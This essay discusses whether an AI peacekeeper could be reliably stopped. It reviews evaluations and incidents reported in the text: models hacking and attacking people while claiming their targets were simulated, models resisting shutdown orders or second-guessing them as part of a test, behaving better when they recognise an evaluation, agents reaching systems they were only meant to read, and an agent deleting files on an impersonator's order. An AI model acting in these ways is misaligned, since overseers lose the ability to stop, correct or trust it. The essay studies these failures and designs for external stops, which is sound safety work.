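AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) notes that AISI had not told them to avoid the internet and was unsure when the agent understood that its actions were real. So one possible excuse was that the model thought the maintainer was part of the exercise.

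Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined this excuse in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the test in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Results for other companies' models were similar but weaker.

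A peacekeeping system that reasoned this way could decide, on equally poor grounds, that a real vote to retire it was a drill. Reading its reasoning might not help an overseer, who would see an apparently innocent explanation for continuing. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid justifications make models harder to monitor.

### Whether training carries over to new situations

Developers cannot train a model on every situation it will meet, so they need good behaviour in training to carry over to new ones. Two 2026 publications by Anthropic researchers give different impressions of how well it does. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues worked with older Claude models that sometimes misbehaved when tested on fictional dilemmas. They trained one to advise people on ethical dilemmas rather than face dilemmas itself, and its misbehaviour on the test fell to about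 zero. Training on Anthropic's written account of how Claude should act, and on stories about AIs that behave well, also helped.

The researchers also trained directly on cases that resembled the test, which improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. The comparison suggests that a model learns something more general from reasons than from correct answers to a familiar kind of question.

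Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability, the study of models' internal workings, is less optimistic. In a December 2026 statement of the team's priorities, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey is judging Anthropic's experience in general, whereas Kutasov and colleagues report particular experiments, so both can be right. Some training generalizes widely, but developers do not yet know how to ensure this.

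Rehearsing many shutdowns and rewarding the model for complying, the obvious way to teach deference to a shutdown order, resembles the direct training that raised the test score and little else. Teaching a model why people need to be able to stop it may work better, but the new situations in these experiments were fictional dilemmas and audits, in which the model had nothing like a peacekeeper's power. Other methods, including the reward that trains agents to have incomplete preferences, have also carried over only in part. Companies' written rules that their models must accept shutdown (discussed in "Stopping a system from outside") depend on the same kind of training.

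### When a model recognises the test

A model that knows it is being tested may behave better than it would elsewhere, which makes a good result less reassuring. UK AISI raises this caveat about its own most encouraging finding, that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. AISI could not rule out that the models behaved differently because they knew they were being evaluated. The July incident led to a similar dispute. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the follow-up tests, and that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or awareness of the test.

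Suppose the founders of an AI peacekeeper think there is a 20 per cent chance that it would resist a real order to retire. An AI that would resist a real order complies in a test if it recognises the test, and resists otherwise. An AI that would obey a real order always passes. The table shows how likely the founders should think it is that the AI would resist a real order after it passes one test.

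| Chance that a resistant AI recognises the test | Chance that an AI that passed would resist a real order |
|---|---|
| **0%** | 0% |
| **50%** | 11% |
| **90%** | 18% |
| **100%** | 20% |

If the AI always recognises tests, the founders learn nothing when it passes one. Repeating the test helps only if the AI sometimes fails to recognise it. If each test independently had a 10 per cent chance of going unrecognised, fifty tests would miss only about 0.5 per cent of resistant AIs. But if the AI can recognise all fifty by some shared feature, the founders learn no more from them than from one.

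Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. In 89 per cent of the cases where Gemini 2.5 Pro was instructed to comply with shutdown but did not do so immediately, it considered whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. One of the Google DeepMind researchers compares this to an escape room, where a voice warns that taking the key will end the game and the player assumes the warning is part of the puzzle. A bad result might therefore overstate the danger. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless advise evaluators to treat such results as important evidence of failure. Their advice is sound if a model can mistake the real world for a test, as Mythos 5 may have done in July.

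Using real work makes tests harder to recognise. Biyani and colleagues had two other models estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. After the shutdown exchange, the estimates were about 0.95 and 0.98 for the two benchmarks and 0.79 for the sessions with real developers. Genuine transcripts from everyday use averaged 0.81, so the estimates did not distinguish the developer sessions from real work. The model being tested might still detect something the other two missed.

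### From tested models to a peacekeeper

These results suggest that an AI peacekeeper would not need a survival instinct to resist shutdown, because an unfinished task and an unclear order of priorities can be enough. Its founders should state that the stop order comes before the mandate and give the system a way to verify the order, since both measures greatly improved compliance in current models. They should also expect some models to verify an order and still carry on.

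These rates cannot be used to predict how an AI would behave when more is at stake. Thorstad warns against treating Palisade's results as strong evidence that an AI would resist when its actions threatened a catastrophe, because they come from one harmless task and the worst of them came from one model. The same caution applies equally to predicting disaster from Grok 4's performance on maths problems and to predicting safety from Fable 5's performance on software tasks. Neither model had weapons, backup copies or decades of work to lose, and neither could have gained much by resisting.

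More tests would not be enough, because a peacekeeper could tell every rehearsal from a real shutdown by checking whether it controlled the world's weapons. Its founders could simulate that control, but they would have to deceive a system that is better than they are at spotting deception. If they waited to test it until it really held power, they might be unable to correct it after the first failure.

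Ordering an AI to suspend itself for a month would reveal little, because a system that accepts a short break may still resist a permanent one. A more informative trial would be to give an AI real authority over a small matter, such as inspecting one type of weapon, and then permanently retire it. States could repeat this with larger powers. Yet an AI that gives up a small power may have complied because resisting was not worthwhile, and that reason would be much weaker for an AI with global resources. Each successful retirement would therefore be good evidence about an AI with slightly more power, but much weaker evidence about one that could defeat everyone who wanted to retire it.

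## Stopping a system from outside

Tests on current models cannot show that a peacekeeping AI would obey an order to retire, so its founders would need a way to stop it that works even if it refuses. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez, a law professor, argues that someone must have both the technical means to stop the system and the authority to use them, and that the law must settle what evidence justifies a stop and whose knowledge counts.

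Even a simple stop mechanism can fail if nobody uses it. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The danger there was in plain view and anyone could have acted, but the governments entitled to stop a superintelligent peacekeeper might not see the danger, or each might wait for another to act.

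### Why Perez does not rely on obedience

Perez concludes from shutdown theory and experiments that nobody can guarantee obedience from inside the agent. Palisade found that most models resisted more often when it moved the instruction to allow shutdown into the system prompt, the standing instructions that rank above the user's. Perez infers that an instruction is only one influence on a model's behavior and that others can outweigh it. Google DeepMind's results suggest that clear instructions have more effect than Perez's account implies, but Perez is right that they can't guarantee obedience.

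Too much obedience is also dangerous. Perez describes a case in which a stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner and told the agent to shut down. The agent complied, deleted its files and transferred its administrative privileges.

Perez therefore turns to the software around the model. When a model "sends" an email, it only produces a request, and a separate program with access to the account sends the email. An operator can cancel the program's password or cut its connection, whatever the model produces. Designers can also limit the program's permissions in advance, so that it can never take certain actions.

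In a peacekeeper, for example, the AI could choose a target, but a simple program that it could not alter would block the launcher until two governments entered their keys. This would give people a veto over each strike, but it would slow the response to an invasion, and an aggressor could bribe or kill a key holder. Soares and colleagues' warning about barriers applies here, because a superintelligence might find a flaw in the program or persuade the key holders. A peacekeeper would also need many permissions, and external controls work best on an agent with few.

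### Where a stop can take effect

Perez identifies six places where someone could halt an AI agent. None of them is sufficient alone, and different organisations usually control them.

| Where people intervene | What may continue or go wrong | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| **The model** | Programs may carry out instructions it has already issued | The company that provides the model |
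| **Connections to tools and services** | The agent's program may find another route | The organisation using the agent |
| **The server running the agent's program** | The program can start again elsewhere | That organisation or a cloud company |
| **The servers running the model** | The program keeps running with its earlier instructions | The company that provides the model |
| **The chips** | Export controls limit who can buy chips, not how owners use them | Chip makers or regulators |
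| **The power supply** | The cut may corrupt the logs, and effects elsewhere remain | A utility or data centre |

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 communicated through a shared store of software components that they were supposed only to read. Perez notes that no existing law or standard covers such a channel. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI took four days to trace it to its own agents. A victim can therefore defend its own computers without being able to stop agents running on someone else's.

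In June 2026, the United States ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Full access returned on July 1. The order worked because a single company controlled access to the models and complied, even though it disputed the decision. A peacekeeper that owned hardware in many countries and earned its own income might not be under any one company's control.

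### Existing legal powers

Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm to see what usually prevents people from stopping a system. Nobody stopped the system in roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents that Perez kept. In 632 cases a stop was possible but did not happen, and in 506 of these people lacked the legal authority. Where the harm was physical or the system acted autonomously, people usually lacked the technical means. The database mostly records things that went wrong, so it probably misses many successful stops. Still, a peacekeeper would act autonomously and in the physical world, so new legal powers alone would probably not be enough to stop it.

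Perez finds that only three laws, the EU's AI Act and one each in South Korea and Vietnam, provide for stopping an AI system in operation. Article 14 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to let a human overseer interrupt them "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings them to a halt in a safe state. Article 26 requires an organisation using such a system to suspend it when there is reason to think it presents a risk. Neither article defines a safe state or lets a public authority operate the stop procedure.

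Neither duty applies yet, because an amending regulation postponed both. It took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products. The National Law Review notes that the first group includes AI used in law enforcement and critical infrastructure. National authorities gained enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, but they cannot use them until member states have set up the authorities.

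Those authorities can order a company to withdraw or disable a risky system. The European Commission can also require a company to withdraw a general-purpose model. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Such a fine would deter a company but would do little to deter a superintelligence with its own weapons. The Act also excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it probably would not cover a peacekeeper.

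In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. Perez doubts that a power spread across so many agencies would work in an emergency. Vietnam's law lets state agencies require a temporary suspension after a serious incident. In the United States, the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026 but not passed by Congress, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown. All these powers are national or European. A treaty would have to create the power to stop a system shared by several rival states.

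### Copies, orders and safe states

Backup copies that protected a peacekeeping system from aggressors would also make it harder for its founders to stop. They would need to stop every copy, because a single surviving one might restart the others. If the system ran at 100 sites and an order to stop had an independent 99 per cent chance of working at each, the chance of stopping every copy would be 0.99 to the 100th power, or about 37 per cent. For a 99 per cent chance overall, the order would need to be about 99.99 per cent reliable at each site.

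The shutdown order also has to reach each site and come from someone entitled to give it. British railways faced a similar problem when a train broke down. The guard warned the next train by laying small explosive charges on the rails behind his own. Under an 1898 rule book, a driver who set one off and then saw no further signal had to treat the lack of a signal as a sign of danger, so the next train could stop even if the railway's communications failed.

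Perez cites proposals to apply the same principle to AI chips, which would run only while someone kept renewing their licence keys. If the founders of a peacekeeper renewed its keys every 30 days, they could retire it by withholding the next renewal, and it would stop within 30 days, or after 15 on average. A shorter period would stop it sooner, but would also let an aggressor disable it by blocking renewal for less time. The method also fails if the peacekeeper can build its own chips.

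Services that depend on the system need a safe fallback for when it is shut down. In July 2013 an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. Its hand brakes were too weak to hold it without the air brakes. When a fire broke out in the locomotive, firefighters shut the engine down following railway instructions, but the procedure did not ensure that the train would stay in place. With the engine off, pressure leaked from the air brakes and the train rolled into the town, where the explosions and fire killed 47 people.

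Perez also imagines a misaligned AI that diverts electricity from a country's desalination plants to its own computers. Even after the AI was stopped, the plants would take days to recover. This is one reason Perez wants the law to require fallbacks that do not depend on AI. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, but the governor vetoed it.

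Aviation has better rules for the period after a stop. When American regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, they let aircraft already in the air complete their flights. They later specified the repairs each aircraft needed before it could fly again. An order to stop a peacekeeper would similarly need to specify which operations it should finish, what should happen to its weapons, and who could allow it to restart.

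### The morning after a ceasefire monitor stops

Suppose that states A and B have ended a war by locking their heavy weapons in 200 depots. An AI supervises the ceasefire. It watches every depot, controls the locks and can shoot down aircraft that cross the ceasefire line. A joint commission of the two states decides to halt the AI because both states suspect that it has been falsifying its reports.

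The parties have agreed on a safe state in advance. Each lock stays shut without power and opens only with a key from each side. The drones land and the interceptors switch off. Technicians from both states stop the AI at every site and cancel its passwords, so commands it has already sent can't open a store or launch a drone. The shutdown succeeds, and the ceasefire still holds at midnight.

By morning, neither state knows whether the other has cut through a lock and removed its weapons, so they have to send people to look. Suppose each inspection team can visit three randomly chosen stores a day, no two teams visit the same store, and teams always notice missing weapons. The table compares a force that kept 20 trained teams with one that let the number fall to four because the AI seemed to make them unnecessary.

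| | 20 trained teams | 4 trained teams |
|---|---|---|
| **Stores visited on the first day** | 60 | 12 |
| **Chance of finding a violation at one store that day** | 30% | 6% |
| **Chance of finding a violation at five stores that day** | 84% | 27% |
| **Days needed to visit every store** | 4 | 17 |

A state that emptied five stores would probably be caught on the first day if there were 20 teams, but probably not if there were four, and the other state would know this. With four teams, each state might then start to rearm as a precaution, even though neither had cheated. The two states could order the AI to stop in either case, but with four teams they might be too frightened to.

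The teams also need to know what each store held before the halt. If only the AI had kept the inventory, the states that stopped it out of suspicion would suspect the inventory too. Human teams would therefore have to seal the stores, photograph the contents and keep their own records from the start. They would usually find nothing that the AI had not already reported, which would make them an obvious target for budget cuts.

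The states could protect the teams by halting the AI for one unannounced day each month and having the teams do its work. These drills would slow the growth of dependence on the AI and reveal any service that failed without it. They would also give anyone cheating one day a month of weaker surveillance, which is a modest risk with 20 teams and a much larger one with four. The drills could not show that the AI would accept a permanent halt.

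### What companies and governments have promised

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027. Anthropic told Axios in November that it currently trains Claude not to undermine human oversight, but it did not promise that the training would succeed.

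Both commitments depend on what a model learns in training, and Perez considers that kind of assurance insufficient. Perez also examined the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These frameworks provide for delaying or withholding a model's development or release, but do not cover halting a model that is already running.

OpenAI proposed a different kind of safeguard on November 30, 2026. *People must remain in control of the future*, by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. The statement says OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its own future.

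OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 4 is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among four equally likely words, so a lower score means better prediction. But perplexity does not directly measure persuasion, hacking or willingness to accept shutdown, and two models with the same score might differ greatly in all three.

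The proposal does not yet restrict anyone. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses it as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That may be too harsh, because OpenAI says the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. If companies kept to that standard, they could not build a peacekeeper whose actions its founders could not follow.

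Any such limit requires outsiders to know what is happening inside the companies. Apollo Research recommends that governments receive reports on automation, which would help, but the law does not require them. Companies have already chosen to publish some figures. Hobbhahn (2026), in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, cites Anthropic's figure that Claude leads 26 per cent of its internal AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

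Apollo Research is also trying to check a company from inside. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six staff would work within OpenAI for four months, looking for attempts by models to subvert the controls on them or on their successors. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by December 4 Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed its access, which might prevent it from reaching a definite finding. The agreement lets Apollo describe such limits publicly. Inspectors with a legal right of access would not depend on the company's consent.

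Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants governments to agree on similar principles. On November 30, his office published *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, which proposes a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Britain will seek agreement on the compact during its 2027 G20 presidency. Other governments have not yet signed it.

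### A treaty without an AI enforcer

States could also try to prevent the most dangerous AI from being built by enforcing a ban themselves. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence until it was safe to continue, possibly for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI.

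The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the treaty would forbid a new training run of that size. People could keep using existing models.

Training on this scale needs many specialised chips, and a few companies make most of them. The coalition would track new chips, search for existing ones and keep inspectors in large data centres. It would prohibit anyone from keeping more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored site. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them running at half speed would need about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations. A hundred such groups could do it in about two weeks if they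 worked together as efficiently. The coalition would therefore also have to find smaller stocks of chips.

Better algorithms would weaken the limit. If training became three times as efficient every year, after four years 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes about 8 × 10²⁵ today. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research that makes progress towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect. This may be the hardest part to enforce, because a few people can develop an algorithm without a large building or an unusual amount of electricity.

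Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal has other drawbacks. The world would give up some of the benefits of better AI, and the United States would lose its technological lead. Inspections could expose secrets, industry and financial markets would suffer, and the controls would create some opportunities for authoritarian rule. Scher and colleagues think racing towards superintelligence is more dangerous, but they accept that governments do not yet have the political will to sign such an agreement.

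The most serious objection is that a treaty like this needs strong enforcement too. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. The coalition would therefore have to use benefits and sanctions to bring in nearly every country, and "sufficiently suppress other AI development" outside it. This might feel much like rule by an AI peacekeeper to countries with no say in the rules.

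Human enforcement can deter ordinary cheating without being perfect. In the arms race described at the start, a state gains 1 point by racing and the penalty is 2, so inspectors would deter racing if they caught more than half of all violations. But if a secret superintelligence would gain its owner 50 points, inspectors who caught half of all attempts would need a penalty of more than 100, and a state that had already succeeded might be too strong to punish. The coalition would have to find and stop the project before it finished, possibly by force.

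The treaty would still be easier to correct than an AI peacekeeper. Its inspectors and soldiers could refuse unlawful orders, governments could replace the officials in charge, and members that lost confidence in it could leave. These options would also make the treaty easier to break. If it collapsed, the race would resume, perhaps with more chips and better algorithms than before, but governments could try to negotiate again, which might not be possible if a peacekeeper went wrong.

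The treaty would also do only part of a peacekeeper's job. It could prevent states from building a rival superintelligence, but it would not stop an invasion of Poland or settle a border dispute. States would still have to rely on armies, alliances and diplomats for that, and accept the risk of war that this brings.
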